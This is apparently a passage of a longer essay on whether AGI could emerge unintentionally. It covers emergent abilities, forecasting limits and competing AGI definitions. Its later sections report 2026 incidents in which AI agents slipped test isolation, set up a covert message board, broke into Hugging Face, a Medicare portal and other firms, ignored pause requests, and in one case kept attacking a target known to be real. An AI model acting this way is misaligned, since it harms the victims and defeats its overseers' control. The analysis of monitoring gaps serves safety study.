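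A deeper problem is that $g$ may not be the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. According to the threefold estimate, methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 of that gain, even after including improvements that other researchers had measured.

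Their explanation is that a few inventions help large projects much more than small ones. In their smallest comparisons, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. They attribute most of the historical gain to the transformer and to a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. If they are right, companies with a lot of compute have gained the most from new methods, and a side project would have to wait longer than the formula predicts. Ho calculated that their results imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year for runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP, which would lengthen the wait from 4.2 years to 5.7.

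Their experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the conclusion about larger runs is a long extrapolation. They also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. But some dependence on scale seems likely, because the formula gives implausible results without it. With a 60-fold improvement each year, one H100 working for 20 hours, the equivalent of Google's 2012 experiment, would be enough to match Grok 4 by the middle of 2029.

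### Reaching yesterday's frontier

Even if the fastest estimate is correct, the formula only gives the date when a small project can match an existing model. Grok 4 is not generally agreed to be AGI, so matching it with $5 million in 2028 would not give a team a system that is generally agreed to be AGI.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips multiply the available compute by 1.5 a year, larger investments by 2.5 and better methods by 3, for a combined growth of roughly tenfold. A side project with a fixed budget would benefit only from better chips and methods, so its compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and match today's frontier in about three years. By then, the large companies' rising investments would have increased their advantage in compute from 100-fold to about 1,650-fold.

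A project that is always behind can reach AGI first only if the projects ahead of it have enough compute for AGI but lack the right method, and the ad team finds that method before any of them do. This could happen, since companies have overlooked good ideas before, and an idea that cut the compute requirement a thousandfold would make the big budgets irrelevant for a while. But the laboratories are looking hard for such ideas, with far more people and AI agents than the ad team has.

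If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the ad team might not recognise the importance of what it had found. A team that found a method like the transformer on 600 chips would probably see a somewhat better click predictor, and it would have to ask for many more chips to see the method's full benefit. At that point, people who are trying to build AGI would notice the method, and they might get much more from it than they expected, which would make the result unforeseen AGI.

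The Chinese company DeepSeek is a real example of a rich newcomer with spare hardware. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade stocks and had bought thousands of chips. By early 2025, DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. This surprised many people who had assumed that only the largest American companies could compete.

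A LessWrong participant once thought that a stock-trading company was the most likely to need general intelligence, and High-Flyer came close to that description. It had a strong financial motive to predict markets, capable engineers and plenty of machines. As far as anyone outside the fund knows, its programs never became more than trading programs. To get broad ability, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up a separate company, DeepSeek, in 2023 with the stated aim of building AGI, and it trained language models on very broad data. DeepSeek is good evidence that an organisation from outside the AI industry can come close to the frontier quickly. It is also evidence that such an organisation does so deliberately, using methods that others have largely shown to work.

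An accidental AGI doesn't have to be the first AGI, however. Once a large company has built one deliberately, the compute needed to build another will keep falling, and within a few years a single department might be able to afford it. Its engineers could then adopt the best available method for some ordinary purpose and get more general ability than they had asked for. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers an extreme version in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. After the first AGI, people would at least know what the method could do, so the engineers could look up what to test for.

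## Experiments on whether abilities appear without warning

Before the first AGI exists, engineers have no list of its abilities to check their model against. They would have to notice new abilities as the model grew, or predict them from smaller versions.

Google's phone keyboard, like its early translation program, was an ordinary product that relied on predicting words. In 2015 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, now a vice president at the company, had a team working on the keyboard's next-word predictions. He told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that he "absolutely did not expect" this kind of prediction to produce general intelligence, and that he knew nobody who claimed it would. In 2021 he stayed up late chatting with LaMDA, the chatbot that had started as Meena, and its abilities shocked him. It could write a short working program that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply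 a new term after he had defined it.

The keyboard program never did any of this. LaMDA's developers had enlarged a language model on purpose. The result surprised one expert at Google, but a colleague, Noam Shazeer, had been working towards it. Experiments on scale can show whether the surprise was avoidable.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), a group mostly from Google that included Jeff Dean, collected examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extending the trend from smaller models.

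"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots published test scores from five families of language models against the compute used to train each model. In most of the tests, the model received a few worked examples followed by a new problem. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, then improved sharply. LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. On a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

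The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the problem, and proposed building a different kind of model of about the same size. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance. GPT-3's developers presumably understood their model better than anyone else, but they misjudged what more compute would do.

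Some prompting and training methods also help only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only in models trained with more than about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a team that tried it on a small model would have had good reason to drop it. These thresholds can change, though. Training on written instructions made small models worse in one study, but other researchers soon got it to work in small models of a different design. Wei and colleagues also expected better data to lower some thresholds.

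Reaching these thresholds was expensive in 2022 and is much less so now. At the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the GPT-3 model that first managed the arithmetic test would cost about $23,000 to train and PaLM about $2.5 million, so a large technology company's advertising department could afford to train either.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and only a completely correct answer earns a point. Then

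$$P(\text{whole answer correct}) = p^{10}$$

| Chance of getting each step right ($p$) | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model gets two more steps right on average, but its score hardly changes. As $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the model gains less than one step, but its score rises from 35 to 90 percent. A plot of the score alone therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply.

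Small tests exaggerate the effect. At $p = 0.6$ the model solves about one problem in 165, so on a test with 100 problems it will more often than not solve none. The chart will then show a success rate of zero, although the true rate is slightly higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear without warning in four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same answers by how many symbols would have to change to make them correct, and the improvement became smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

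Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed cases. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed signs of emergence. One of the 2022 researchers had compiled a list of cases by hand, and more than 92 percent of them involved two rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option is the model's top choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a sudden leap deliberately. They took simple image programs that improved steadily with size and counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff. Scored this way, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

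Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that small models gave more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this didn't explain why the scores rose sharply when they did, or let anyone predict the model size at which it would happen. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities were mirages, but they didn't claim that language models can't have any.

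The critique is convincing about the measurements, but it's less reassuring about accidents than it might seem, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A program that needs ten steps to break into a computer network achieves little if it fails at the ninth, but a modest improvement at each step could make it succeed nearly every time. The people affected would experience a sudden change even though the underlying skill had grown gradually, and only someone who tracked the success rate of each step could have warned them.

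Some jumps may also be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used smoother measures and still found abrupt changes in several of them at once, including word length and vocabulary. Because the models were small, the result is weak evidence about whether a large one could suddenly become good at law and engineering.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

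OpenAI made the best-known public attempt to predict a frontier model's performance in advance. Its main forecast concerned loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

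Here $C$ is training compute and $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Shortly after training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. Most predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

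But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method only worked on problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there was no success rate to extrapolate. It could therefore forecast how much GPT-4 would improve at things small models could already occasionally do, but not whether GPT-4 would gain an ability the small models never showed, which is the kind of ability the accident scenario depends on.

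Trends in earlier models' performance are sometimes a poor guide to how a later model will do. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse as they got larger. Extending that trend would have led to the prediction that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

GPT-4's exam results are the closest real parallel to the ad program that learns to argue a legal case. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-4 specifically for exams, and its published forecasts covered loss and programming, not law. But OpenAI wanted broad ability, and it knew about the result before release because it had given the model dozens of exams.

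### Forecasting since 2025

Single abilities are still hard to forecast, even though researchers now have many more models to study. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) rechecked 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores rose predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with size, or rose suddenly. So most departures from the trend may not be sudden gains, and in some cases models would do worse than expected.

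The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on one test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one group's models and followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups had used some of the same training data, but there were differences such as the design of the models and the number of answer choices. A company can't safely assume that another group's published trend will hold for its own model.

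Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30 percent. If the three wrong options have about 23 percent each, the model picks the right one, but if one of them has 40 percent, it picks that instead. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 30 percent could therefore still get the score wrong.

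Loss itself is easier to predict if a team tries enough combinations of training settings on its small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as how fast a model adjusts its numbers, using models small enough to train in under an hour on one chip. They could not find a reliable relation between size and loss with 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They warn that small errors still add up when anyone extends the curve to much larger models.

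They also rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, including abilities nobody could have named beforehand. If that is right, a company can know quite precisely how well its next model will predict text without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Newer forecasting methods use more than a model's average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts test scores from the model's loss on individual pieces of text. Its average error on 66 tests was about 2 percentage points, 44 percent lower than that of a widely used method.

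Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and measure the probability it assigns to each word. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, so the method gives it something like partial credit. The researchers used this method to rank 18 models on hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation, it scored 0.81 and ordinary loss scored 0.36.

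The same idea helps during a training run. Patel and colleagues used early versions of a model to predict its scores after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods. If this held for a 100-day run at constant speed, engineers could make a useful forecast on about the sixth day, in time to stop the run or prepare for its result. But the runs in the experiments were far smaller than Grok 4's.

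Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when language models would suddenly acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. He trained 30 small models with identical settings. Before a model can perform induction, it develops a component that keeps track of the previous word. When that component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, typically with a lead time of about 15 percent of the training run.

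Howe then ran a harder test, using an artificial language in which tracking the previous word was useful in itself and blocking the models from acquiring induction. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, and he needed a more elaborate rule to avoid false alarms. So researchers can get advance warning of even an abrupt change if they already know which component comes first. Nobody knows what the equivalent component would be for general intelligence, or whether there is one.

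Forecasters have to choose an ability before they can use any of these methods. Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions to the relevant kind of problem, and Howe needed a known precursor. A laboratory that wants AGI could collect expert solutions for hundreds of jobs and check its model against them every few days, which would make unforeseen AGI less likely. The ad team would have no reason to collect legal arguments or engineering plans, so better forecasting does very little to prevent unintended AGI.

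### A steady average and a jump on one test

Averages over many tests rise much more smoothly than individual scores. Suppose there are 60 tests, and models go from 0 to 100 percent on a different one each month. The average climbs by about 1.7 points every month for five years. But somebody who cares about only one test will see no progress for months or years and then complete success.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has behaved like such an average. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, so the pace has hardly changed.

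Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was far more abrupt. This test puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, and the AI must work out the goal and rules by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 percent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). At its usual pace, the Capabilities Index would have risen by about 7 points in that time.

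The change was a little less sudden than those two scores suggest, since the foundation had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about 30 percent in July. The scores also come from different companies' models, so they don't show what happens when one company enlarges one design. The test was public, which gave laboratories a reason to work on the skills it requires, so the change is poor evidence that abilities appear when nobody is trying to produce them. It is still good evidence that a company can't use a steady index to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

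On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with different software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A company that tested Astra only in the standard way would have underestimated it by 37 points. Later training can make a similar difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute score very differently, because further training often brings out abilities they already had. So a team could test a model after a large training run, find nothing remarkable, and discover that it can do much more a few months later when somebody connects it to better tools.

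### Whether people would agree that AGI had arrived

Good measurements would help only if people knew what result to look for, and current tests are becoming inadequate for the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. METR therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that could do a week's work from one that could do a month's.

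The answer also depends on how often the model has to succeed. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, reports that the length of job an AI can do alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate goes from 50 to 80 percent. If the AI were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, the drop would be smaller:

$$12\ \text{hours} \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 3.9\ \text{hours}$$

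So the AI must also fail at a fair number of short jobs. One observer may say it can do a day's work, while another says it can't be trusted with an afternoon's.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also sell products that benefit from the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose test Astra got its most striking score, does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that its puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

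Agüera y Arcas thinks language models already have general intelligence. He told the Poggio Lab that they are better than people at many things, though their abilities are uneven. He also said he finds it "extremely confusing" when experts deny that the models have general intelligence, as he admitted most do. Demis Hassabis, who also works at Google, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He says today's systems still can't learn continuously from experience, remember reliably or reason consistently.

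Agüera y Arcas agrees that models lack real long-term memory and that simply enlarging them won't provide it. The two men differ on whether a system needs such a memory to count as generally intelligent, a question no experiment can settle.

Others set different thresholds for AGI. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick defined it in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there. The same month, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, which is supposed to go well beyond AGI, had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun's standard resembles the one Rodney Brooks proposed in 2019.

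People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing about whether a machine qualifies, however capable it becomes, so their dispute doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu's essay argues that it does, because the arguments would stop if somebody had built AGI. But the essay itself describes four incompatible definitions. OpenAI's is based on economic value, Google DeepMind's on a profile of mental abilities, Anthropic's on speeding up research, and that of François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, on the efficiency of learning.

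AGI could therefore arrive without experts agreeing that it had. Suppose an AI matched people at programming in 2026, at legal work in 2027 and at learning from experience in 2029, but couldn't drive until 2035. Each expert could pick a different year without getting any fact wrong. A manager at the ad team's company who used LeCun's standard would see no cause for alarm until 2035, but one who used Agüera y Arcas's would have raised the alarm in 2021, about a chatbot that Agüera y Arcas now calls "really dumb" by today's standards.

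Companies also have less need than they once did to settle whether AGI has arrived. Some terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to depend on its arrival, so the two companies would at some point have had to decide whether one of them had built it. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced that condition, and that Brockman told journalists AGI was now more of a spiritual concept.

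## What companies learned late about their own systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several of the richest AI companies broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing, although their developers had meant to keep them away from real targets. A break-in is much easier to recognise than an AGI, since experts may never agree on whether a machine is one. The time the companies took to discover the break-ins is some evidence about the fourth condition for an accident, that nobody recognises the result in time.

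This evidence is indirect. These companies are trying to build AGI and regularly test their models for new abilities, so they could notice general intelligence quickly even if they are slow to notice an intrusion. But an intrusion leaves records and a victim who may complain, while a new ability can go unused until somebody asks for it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents that should have been confined to OpenAI's test systems carried out a large intrusion into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

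The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems.

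OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions by misusing a piece of shared infrastructure, which they turned into a message board. There were signs of this long before the attack:

- **12 May:** An agent left the first message.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
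- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue.
- **4 July:** Heavy agent activity put the shared system out of service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day.
- **8 July:** OpenAI had rebuilt the system. The same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new board.
- **11 July:** The large intrusion into Hugging Face began.
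- **19 July:** An alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began, and took 69 days from the first message to understand what its agents were doing. The company admits that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

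The leaders who handled the outage in July either did not know about the message board another team had seen in May or did not know how much it mattered. They treated the problem as a fault in a shared system, repaired it and restarted the tests. When somebody at a company notices something strange, the observation has to reach a person who understands it and can stop the project. That is difficult in a large organisation, as Jeff Dean found when Google grew too big for him to know what its projects were.

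Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but at first did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the breach to its model only after the agents had spent several more days attacking OpenAI itself and had gained control of one of its research clusters.

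Some of the agents' conduct was a by-product of training. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. One training run had also rewarded agents for solving problems by forbidden means. OpenAI later reviewed that run and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on. The company could in principle have noticed this at the time, but it had since improved its monitoring program using what it learned from the incident, so the trend was probably much harder to find beforehand.

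This supports part of the case for an accident, since training for one purpose changed the agents' behaviour in a way that OpenAI neither wanted nor noticed. It is weaker evidence that such training produces general intelligence. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI scored the test, and the extra work gained them no points. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

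### A question about skin medicines

The break-in at an Australian government website is closer to the advertising scenario, because OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions and was not testing hacking skills. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that such questions train a model to find and analyse public information.

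The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Anyone who checked only the agent's answer would have learned only about spending on skin medicines, just as the imaginary ad team learns only about clicks. The agent's ability to break into the portal didn't matter until the agent met an obstacle. So a project with a harmless goal can use a dangerous ability without anyone asking for it. But this project used a very capable general model that OpenAI had built deliberately.

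Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how OpenAI found and reported the breach. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon.

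Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after the email. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email, about three months after it happened. The government announced the intrusion on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

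OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. On 10 September, at least four weeks after learning of the intrusion, the company said in an email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's summary.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. The company needed time to find one intrusion among billions of runs, but it could have sent a warning quickly once it had, so the weeks between the discovery and the email are harder to excuse. If a company built AGI by accident, a similar delay in warning others could matter even if its tests worked perfectly.

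### What Anthropic and Google found

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public admission, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs that day and halted its cyber tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The details are in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

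The tests came from Irregular, a company that runs security exercises for AI laboratories. Claude models had to break into the computers of a fictional organisation and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models attacked three real organisations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

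The models' written reasoning shows how easily a system can misjudge its own situation. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, which would have made its plan wrong, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic sees this as hopeful but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A company would be unwise to rely on a system to report when something has gone wrong.

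The intrusions happened in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If inspectors had read a random fraction $f$ of the records, their chance of coming across at least one would have been

$$P(\text{at least one}) \approx 1-(1-f)^6$$

Reading 1,000 records would have given about a 4 percent chance of finding the behaviour. An even chance would have required reading 11 percent of the records, or more than 15,000. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare behaviour. Anthropic found it within two days because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to search for. If an ability were unexpected, the company might have equally complete records but not know what to look for.

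In May, a version of Google's Gemini had also gained access to the systems of three real companies during Irregular's tests, because their names matched those of fictional companies in the exercise. The model guessed passwords or used publicly available login details, and stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

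Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google said it had not published the incidents because its safety measures had worked. This explanation is only partly convincing. The model did stop, which is better than what Opus 4.7 did, but it had already entered the companies' systems, and the barrier that should have kept it offline had failed.

### How long the companies took

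| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told others | Event to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days from the start | 1 day |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: 24 September | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
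| Claude models enter three organisations | From April; exact dates unknown | 24 July | Organisations: from 27 July; public: 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Gemini enters three companies | May; exact dates unknown | Unknown, but apparently by late July | Public: 18 September | Unknown | Unknown, but apparently at least 7 weeks |
| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Public: by 26 August | Unknown | Unknown |
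| Anthropic's fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | Public: by 19 September | Unknown | Unknown |

The estimate in Google's row is based on Irregular's statement that it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions the fourth incident at Anthropic and reports Meta's statement that its case involved neither an escape from a secure test nor an advanced attack.

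Many of the discoveries in the table followed from the alert at OpenAI on 19 July. The alert led OpenAI to run its own search, which uncovered the Medicare intrusion, and to make its announcement, which prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, which is probably why Irregular alerted Google. Without the 19 July alert, several of these intrusions might have remained unknown for much longer.

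This also means that the delays are a poor measure of how hard each intrusion was to find. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected longer than the Medicare one mainly because it happened earlier. Both companies found the intrusions once they searched records they already had. An average delay would mostly reflect how long before July the agents misbehaved.

The table leaves out undiscovered incidents and those that companies kept to themselves. Google's would be missing if a newspaper had not reported it. These omissions probably make companies look faster than they are. But staff may also have stopped other intrusions within minutes and seen no reason to announce them, which would make companies look slower than they are. Public reports do not show which effect is larger.

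The advertising department could do better or worse than these companies. Its program might only produce a number for each ad and be unable to reach another company's computers, so there would be no intrusion to miss. But if the department gave the program the tools that agents now use, the department would probably have fewer people watching for strange behaviour than a laboratory trying to build AGI.

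### Cyber skill as a by-product

Anthropic did find out early how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before others had similar tools. It said these abilities had come with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and that it had not explicitly trained the model for them.

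This is one of the best real examples of an important ability arising as a by-product. A program skilled enough with code to repair a flaw is often skilled enough to exploit it. Although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained for this ability, it had good reason to expect that making its models better at programming would also make them better at hacking. It had been running cyber tests since February 2025, beginning with a set of 40 challenges, and had added harder ones as its models improved.

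The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently checked the claim of unusual ability. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. The institute also asked it to carry out a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

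The number of steps completed rose moderately, while the outcome changed from never finishing to sometimes finishing. All-or-nothing scoring produces this kind of jump. The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended company because it had no human defenders trying to stop the attack.

Mythos Preview is good evidence that a model can develop a dangerous ability its company didn't directly train for, and that the company can recognise the ability before release. Anthropic had a list of abilities to test for that included cyber skill, whereas an ad team would have no such list.

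### Warnings before release

OpenAI also had warning from its tests of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety rules. It paused some internal work and strengthened its controls. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level, and two days later began a limited release with restrictions on the model's most powerful cyber abilities.

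The public had 27 days' notice that Astra might be unusually dangerous. OpenAI deserves credit for making its first statement deliberately uncertain, because a company that waits for proof may act too late. But the statement came only 17 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, when governments and journalists were watching closely, and the company might have been less cautious without that scrutiny.

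OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the model had failed its safety evaluations. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's agents had broken the same kinds of limits in June and July, so by September the company had learned to test for this behaviour.

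These are the strongest cases of 2026 against the idea that a rich company would deploy a very capable program without understanding it. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back. But as with Google's refusal to release Meena, the decision concerned a model that people inside the company were already running.

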